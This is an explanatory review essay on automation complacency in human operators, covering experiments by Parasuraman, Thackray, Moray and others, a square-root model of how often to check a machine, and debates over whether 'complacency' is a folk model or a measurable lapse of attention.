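Gawron describes a 1996 chapter by Parasuraman, Molloy, Mouloua and Hilburn that compared automation with manual work. People again did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand. Those who also looked for engine malfunctions without help found 70 per cent of them, while those who supervised an automatic monitor caught less than 40 per cent. Pilots also had this problem, with a detection rate below 60 per cent.

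| | Thackray and Touchstone, 1989 | Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | One session of two hours | Four sessions of thirty minutes |
| Other work | Looking for Xs among the same altitude figures | Tracking and fuel management by hand |
| Comparison | An aid or no aid | Constant or changing reliability |
| Effect on detecting failures | Slower for the first failure, little difference in the number found | Fewer found with constant reliability, but only with other work to do |

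### Why other work matters

In the simple formula for how often an operator should check the pump, T = √(2c / λd), the time between checks grows with the square root of c, which measures how much a check disrupts her other work. If she has nothing else to do, c is close to zero. If she has to look away from a target that drifts whenever she ignores it, c might be four times as large, which doubles the time between checks. If she also comes to believe that failures happen a quarter as often, the time doubles again, so an operator who used to check every two minutes would check every eight.

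This may explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little. Their students had to keep scanning the altitude figures to spot the Xs, and the matching pairs appeared in those same figures. They could check the aid as part of work they were already doing, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues' participants had to leave one task to check on another. The students evidently did keep scanning, because they found the Xs as quickly at the end of the two hours as at the beginning.

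Constant reliability alone cannot explain the different outcomes. The air traffic aid did not alternate between good and bad periods either, yet students with the aid found almost as many of the pairs it missed as students without it. Its record was most like the constant-reliability conditions in the 1993 experiment, which did not worsen monitoring when that was the only task. The two experiments therefore agree more than they first appear to, although one compared an aid with no aid and the other compared two kinds of automation. The instructions may also have mattered, since Thackray and Touchstone stressed the students' role as backup.

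### Reliable, or just predictable?

The 1993 experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, though it is often taken to show that people neglect reliable machines. The constant conditions included automation with consistently low reliability. If people decided how closely to monitor a machine only by how often it failed, those using this automation should have watched it closely.

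One possible explanation is that people form an opinion of a machine early and then stop revising it. When the machine's reliability changes every ten minutes, users keep finding that their opinion is wrong, so they have to keep checking. They have less reason to check if its reliability is constant, whether high or low. The result is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because the researchers counted the failures people caught and did not measure how their opinions changed.

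Reliability itself does seem to matter in other experiments. Gawron reports that the 1996 chapter describes one in which people caught a smaller share of automation failures when the automation was more reliable. Such percentages need care, because each miss has a larger effect when there are fewer failures to catch. If there are twenty malfunctions and the automation handles 90 per cent of them, the operator has two left to catch, and missing one lowers her score by 50 percentage points. If the automation handles half of them, she has ten to catch, and missing one lowers her score by ten points.

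Evidence about where people look avoids this difficulty. In an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, which Gawron also describes, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances in a ship's systems. When some alarms were false, the students checked the automated systems more often but took longer to solve problems. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding in the pasteurization plant that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

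Making a good machine less reliable from time to time might keep operators alert, but Bainbridge's objection applies here as well. Operators could stop trusting the machine, and they would have more real failures to deal with. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This would vary their work without making the machine any worse, and the transfer that Kessel and Wickens found suggests that it could also make them better monitors.

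### A questionnaire for complacency

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, an employer might want to identify them in advance. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale for this purpose and published it in full in 1993. According to Gawron, they wrote twenty statements about everyday automation and asked 139 undergraduates to rate them on a five-point scale. A factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, produced five factors: general views of automation, confidence, reliance, trust, and complacency about safety. Another 175 undergraduates gave similar results.

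One statement on the scale is that people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller. Someone who agrees may only be reporting a fact about banks, and could still check her balance after every withdrawal. The scale, which has the word "potential" in its name, therefore measures attitudes that might lead to complacency. Only an experiment can show whether people with high scores monitor less.

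Prinzel and colleagues ran such an experiment for NASA in 2001. According to Gawron, forty undergraduates did a version of the three flight tasks in two forty-minute sessions a day apart. The researchers split them into two groups at the median score on the scale. The group with more complacency potential monitored the automation less well, and the researchers concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent.

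But the same group also did worse at tracking, which everyone did by hand. A tendency to neglect the automatic monitor does not explain this, since it should, if anything, leave more attention for tracking. The scale seems to have partly picked out people who were less attentive or less skilled in general.

The other questionnaires support this interpretation. Scores on the complacency scale correlated at 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The second correlation means that complacency scores and everyday lapses shared about half of their variation. To show that the complacency scale adds something beyond the measure of lapses, an experimenter would have to compare people who report equally many lapses but differ in complacency potential.

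The Prinzel study is some evidence that the scale predicts monitoring, but no evidence that it does so because it measures complacency. Forty students are also too few to justify choosing pilots or plant operators by their scores on it. Parasuraman and Riley cited two studies in which general attitudes to automation did not predict how much people relied on it, which is another reason for caution.

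### Machines that almost never fail

The air traffic aid missed one matching pair in twelve. Engineers hope safety equipment will fail much less often, but rarer failures are harder to study. If a system fails once every 1,000 hours, a researcher who tests each person for two hours would need 10,000 people to observe twenty natural failures. Experimenters therefore insert failures deliberately. A participant who encounters several in an afternoon has good reason to expect more, unlike an operator whose machine has run for a year without trouble.

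Researchers can get closer to that operator's position by looking only at how people respond to the first failure. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, the aid made a clear difference at that point, and people using it took fourteen seconds longer to respond. In that time, two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each would come 3.8 nautical miles closer, and en-route controllers normally keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five miles apart. The first failure came about fifteen minutes into the session, so the experiment did not test how people would respond after months of good service.

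Experience with real equipment does not guarantee a quick response either. In an experiment Gawron describes, Riley's automation failed while pilots were using it, and a third of them kept using it throughout the failure. In a 1997 study by Beringer and Harris, 24 pilots took between 12.7 and 263 seconds to respond when a simulated attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether an aircraft is level, slowly became inaccurate. The failure was gradual, as in the 1968 study, and gradual failures are hard to notice, so the long delays cannot all be attributed to complacency.

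More recent studies of automation and AI address related questions. In their 2025 flight simulator study, Ranes and colleagues measured when aviators handed tasks over, not how many of the automation's failures they caught, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the 1993 result. In Klingbeil and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the people who encountered AI errors were deciding whether to accept individual pieces of advice, not continuously watching a system that was already acting on its own.

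Körber's study of automated driving is closer to the problem that worried Wiener and Curry. But his drivers paid less attention because of an introduction that encouraged trust, not because they had seen the car drive well for longer. To test for the 1993 effect in a modern car, a researcher would have to vary how consistently the automation performed, give drivers another task, and count the failures they missed.

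## When is a missed failure complacency, and when is it sensible attention?

An operator with several things to watch will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh counted the failures that people missed, but researchers cannot tell from such a count whether an operator was careless or sensibly looking elsewhere. If complacency means checking a machine less than its risk of failure warrants, researchers must work out how much checking that risk warrants before they call anyone complacent.

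### How often to look at a dial

John Senders, who studied how people watch instruments, proposed a standard for attention in 1964. He suggested that a practised observer looks at each instrument as often as the sampling theorem requires, which is more often for instruments whose needles move faster. Moray describes a test of this idea that Senders and three colleagues published in 1966. Observers watched four voltmeters whose needles moved at random, some faster than others, and pressed a button when a voltage passed a set limit. Beginners scanned the dials in very different ways, and some went clockwise from one to the next. After several hours of practice, all of them looked at each dial about as often as the theorem predicted.

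Moray concluded that the observers had unconsciously learned how fast each needle moved. Pilots' eye movements also fitted the theorem, and did so better than the pilots' own accounts of where they looked. To find out whether a pilot neglected an instrument, researchers should therefore record the pilot's eye movements and not rely on asking.

The theorem also shows when an observer cannot keep up, however conscientious she is. If four dials need 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 looks per second, and each look takes 0.4 seconds, following all four takes 60 per cent of her time. A fifth dial that needs 1.6 looks per second would raise the total to 124 per cent, so she would have to neglect something.

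Hard-to-read displays make missed failures more likely because operators have to look at them for longer. Moray and a colleague recorded the eye movements of radar operators second by second. The operators seldom looked at one information board, but once they did, there was a 69 per cent chance that they would still be looking at it a second later. This works out at about three seconds per visit, compared with two for the radar target. Moray thought that the board held a lot of information and was difficult to read. If an operator misses something on the radar during those three seconds, the cause is the board's poor design rather than complacency.

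Other experiments did not always match the theorem. Hamilton did not get Senders's result in a similar task, and suggested that people follow the theorem only when they are working near their limit, and use less efficient conscious strategies when they have effort to spare. In an experiment by Moray and two colleagues, people who could control how fast the information arrived settled into looking at fixed intervals. The theorem therefore describes busy, practised observers fairly well, but a supervisor whose plant has run quietly for months is neither busy nor practised at catching failures.

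### What a look costs

Senders's rule describes how to follow a needle but doesn't address whether following it is worth the effort. Sheridan's 1970 analysis included both the effort of looking and the risk of not looking. An estimate based on the last look gets less accurate as time passes, so the best interval between looks balances the effort of another look against the growing risk of acting on an old reading. Moray pointed out that working out this interval and keeping track of when it ends is an extra task that puts the operator under more pressure.

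A supervisor of automation is mainly looking for failures, so the rule for how often to check a pump, T = √(2c / λd), suits her better. Here c is the cost of a look, λ the hourly failure rate and d the hourly cost of an unnoticed failure. The rule is a simple illustration, much cruder than Sheridan's analysis, and assumes that failures are rare, that each lasts until someone finds it, and that a look always reveals it. Each hour, the operator pays c / T for looking and λdT / 2 for unnoticed failures. The total is lowest where a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on looking as it would add in damage:

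c / T² = λd / 2, so T = √(2c / λd)

The table applies the rule to two machines, with c = 1 and d = 200 for both.

| | Poorer machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.01 per hour | 0.0001 per hour |
| Best interval between looks | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average time before she notices a failure | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average damage from each failure | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total cost per hour | 2 | 0.2 |

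An ideal operator of the more reliable machine takes ten times as long to notice a failure, and each failure does ten times as much damage. She is still right to check less often, because failures are a hundred times rarer and her total losses are a tenth as large. An investigator who arrives after one of those failures sees only that nobody checked the machine for hours.

The rule also accounts for how serious a failure would be. Moray expected operators to look more often at the variables that matter most, and under this rule, if a failure does four times as much damage per hour, the best interval between checks is half as long. Where an unnoticed failure could kill someone within minutes, even an excellent record would not justify checking only every ten hours.

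### Complacent, sceptical or well adjusted

In 2000 Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argued that a missed signal alone does not prove complacency, since an operator who monitors at the best possible rate will also miss some signals. To prove complacency, a researcher has to establish the best rate and show that the operator looked less often than that. In 2003 Moray distinguished complacent monitoring from sceptical monitoring, in which the operator looks more often than the best rate, and from well-adjusted monitoring, which he called "eutactic".

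Three operators of the poorer machine show the difference:

| | Sceptical | Well adjusted | Complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks every | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Cost of looking, per hour | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cost of unnoticed failures, per hour | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Total cost per hour | 4.25 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Average time before noticing a failure | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |

The sceptic notices failures soonest, so she would score best in any experiment that measured only detection. But her constant checking does as much harm as her complacent colleague's neglect, because it keeps her from other work. Whether an operator counts as sceptical or complacent also depends on the machine. An operator who checks every four hours is complacent about the less reliable machine, but would be sceptical about the more reliable one, which needs checking only every ten hours.

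Critics also argue, according to the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, that an operator can look at a failure and still miss it. Whether she detects a signal depends on how clearly it stands out from the noise and how much evidence she wants before she acts, not on how often she looks. A pilot who checks an altimeter every ten seconds but misreads it has made a mistake without neglecting the instrument.

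Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. Aerossurance quotes them as writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They could have had in mind a design like the radar operators' information board.

Their standard is hard to apply outside a laboratory, but SKYbrary's summary goes too far in calling defective monitoring impossible to establish on the grounds that nobody can define the best rate. The rule contains a square root, so an investigator who is wrong about the failure rate by a factor of four is wrong about the best interval by only a factor of two. Checking at twice or half the best interval raises the operator's total cost by just 25 per cent. Rough figures are therefore enough to identify someone who checks a tenth as often as she should, but they cannot settle a case in which she checks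 half as often.

A bigger problem is that the operator does not know the failure rate either. Suppose the better machine has run for 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time shifts, without a failure. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.003 per hour, and at that rate she should look about every 1.8 hours. If she looks every two hours, she is sceptical judged by the machine's true failure rate, but cautious and quite reasonable judged by what she could have known. If she looks every ten hours, she has guessed correctly, but her evidence did not justify her confidence. As with misuse, only judging operators by what they could have known avoids hindsight, and a researcher who does this has to specify what operators knew as well as how the machine behaved.

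The standard also does not include the reason someone looked too rarely. The crew that crashed near Miami in 1972 clearly checked their altitude less often than a descending airliner required, but they were preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light. Moray's definition covers distraction, ignorance and smugness. This makes complacency possible to measure, but the definition no longer matches what most pilots and investigators mean by the word.

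### The 1993 result by this standard

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed. They did not compare how often participants checked the automation with how often they ideally should have. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, the study's result shows how well participants detected failures, but leaves open whether anyone was complacent.

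Sensible attention could explain the result for highly reliable automation, because participants using it had more to gain from attending to the tracking and fuel tasks, but it could not explain the result for consistently unreliable automation. Moray's 1980 report lends some support to the other explanation, that participants stopped revising an early opinion of the machine. He noted that people give too much weight to early events in a series and are unwilling to change their minds on later evidence. Such participants may have checked the automation too rarely without feeling self-satisfied.

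Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to answer this question in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to departures from that strategy. Their model implied that participants should look at the automated task equally often regardless of how reliable the automation was.

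This can happen, despite the apparent conflict with the square-root rule, when failures are brief. The rule assumes that a failure lasts until someone finds it, so a late look is still useful. In many experiments, including Wickens and Kessel's tracking task, a failure disappears after a few seconds, and the participant either catches it in time or scores a miss. Suppose that each failure shows for 10 seconds, and that the penalty is 1 for a look and 50 for a miss. Looking every 10 seconds catches every failure, and looking more often gains nothing. Looking every 20 seconds halves the penalty for looking but misses half the failures. The reduction in the looking penalty is proportional to the increase in misses, so a compromise is never better than both extremes, and the participant should look either every 10 seconds or not at all. Looking is worthwhile as long as the automation misses more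 than one failure every 500 seconds. The participant should therefore look equally often whether the aid misses one failure every two minutes or one every eight. The example shows that the best strategy depends on how useful a late look is, though it is not Bagheri and Jamieson's model.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from earlier experiments and found that people monitored automation less efficiently when its reliability was constant and high. This counts against the idea that they were simply being sensible. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If a good record made people complacent, their monitoring should have worsened as the record grew, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit the results.

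That conclusion is persuasive about gradual complacency, but less so if people judged the automation too favourably at the start and slowly corrected themselves, which would also make their monitoring more efficient over time. By Moray's definition, they would have been complacent at first if they were looking too rarely, not just at the wrong moments. The result also depends on how much weight the modellers gave each task. A participant who cared more about tracking than they assumed would look inefficient even while doing what she thought best.

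### Is complacency a folk model?

Wiener asked in 1981 whether "complacency" was a useful term. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that it was not. They used "folk model" to mean an everyday explanation that researchers treat as if it were scientific. Complacency was their main example, and they made three criticisms of such models.

The first was that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. SKYbrary lists some substitutes that authors have offered for complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (no longer knowing what is going on around you). Looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour helps an investigator no more than looking for complacency, because neither word describes how the feeling arises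 or how it makes the controller less vigilant.

Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that folk models cannot be falsified and that people apply them to situations the models were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of what people do.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against criticisms that Dekker, Hollnagel and David Woods had made across two papers. They argued that researchers could measure all three concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and could support these measures with computer models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance. For example, two pilots may land equally well even though one is nearly overwhelmed, and a measure of workload could show which would fail if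 an engine caught fire.

The reply makes a convincing case that claims about trust can be falsified. Muir predicted that trust in a machine would rest first on predictability and last on faith, and her own data showed the opposite order. The reply is less convincing on prediction, since trust ratings have often been a poor guide to how much people rely on automation. It also did not settle the dispute over complacency, which was not one of the three ideas that Parasuraman and colleagues set out to defend.

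*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, published four years before the folk-model paper, had already given part of the answer. It describes a computer model in which a network of simple units learns by changing the strength of its connections. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of changing reliability, of a more complex task, and of handing control back to the operator from time to time, which resembles Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual work in every shift. Because the model specifies a mechanism in enough detail to program, it does more than give the effect a new label. But it explained results that researchers already had, and other mechanisms might explain them equally well. It also produced the effect without anything like self-satisfaction, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than that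 "complacency" is the right word for it.

### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave the fullest answer in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They explained complacency by how people divide their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one, as in the 1993 experiment. Under their definition, which accepted Moray's main point, an operator is complacent if she monitors automation less often than some standard or optimal rate and this observably affects the system's performance.

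Parasuraman and Manzey connected complacency with automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which she follows wrong advice. An operator makes an error of omission if she misses a burst pipe because the leak aid gave no alarm, and an error of commission if she shuts down a sound pipe because the aid reported a leak and she did not check the pressure gauge. In both cases she gave too little attention to available information, so the researchers treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process.

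Eye tracking provides some of the most direct evidence for this account. In a simulation that Metzger and Parasuraman published in 2005, air traffic controllers worked with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to report had looked at the radar display less. The 1993 experiment lacked this link between missed failures and where people were looking. But the result does not show that the controllers looked too little. A controller with a good aid ought to look at the radar less than one without, so her behaviour without the aid is not the standard Moray asked for.

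Counting how often operators look can also miss a lapse of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey discussed cases in which people looked at the right information and still followed wrong advice, apparently without taking in what they saw. Bainbridge had noticed the same thing in operators who copied down readings without registering them. An operator could therefore look as often as Senders's theorem or the square-root rule requires and still be inattentive.

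Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This seems to conflict with Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that monitoring became more efficient over time. The two are compatible if practice improves people's monitoring without bringing it up to the standard, but a study that measures only missed failures cannot show how far below the standard they remain.

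This work answers most of Dekker and Hollnagel's first charge. Complacency now has measurable parts: how often a person looks, what else she has to do, how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be. The definition is also close to what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, because it concerns behaviour rather than feelings. Bagheri and Jamieson's study largely answers the charge about falsification. They specified the best monitoring strategy in advance, compared people's monitoring with it, and concluded that complacency was the wrong explanation.

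Investigators still overgeneralise the word "complacency". Aerossurance collected examples, including a police helicopter pilot who flew on through worsening weather and passed up chances to land, an airline pilot who doubled his rate of climb at the cabin crew's request, and an organisation's approach to parachuting. No one in these cases was accused of failing to monitor automation, so experiments on monitoring do not explain what they did.

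In a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed that investigators instead ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it correctly and accepted it. In 2015, track workers near Doncaster walked back along a line open to trains, because they had done so earlier that day without trouble, and had a near miss. They all agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. Innes-Jones would have asked whether they thought a train was unlikely or thought the time saved was worth the danger. The same distinction applies to the pump. An operator who checks it too seldom may have underestimated the failure rate λ, in which case better information could help her, or she may care less than her employer does about the damage d, in which case it probably would not.

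Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a more practical standard in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants checked. Participants checked too little to verify the aid's advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. People who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked more, which suggests that practice with failures can increase checking where simple practice does not.

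Their standard doesn't require estimating a best rate, because the designer of a simulated plant knows exactly which readings would confirm or rule out a diagnosis. But it measures whether a check was complete, not whether it was worth making. If verifying a diagnosis takes two minutes and the aid is wrong once in a hundred times, an operator who verifies every diagnosis spends, on average, 200 minutes for each error she finds. That time is well spent if the error would wreck a reactor vessel, but probably wasted if it would only spoil a few litres of juice.
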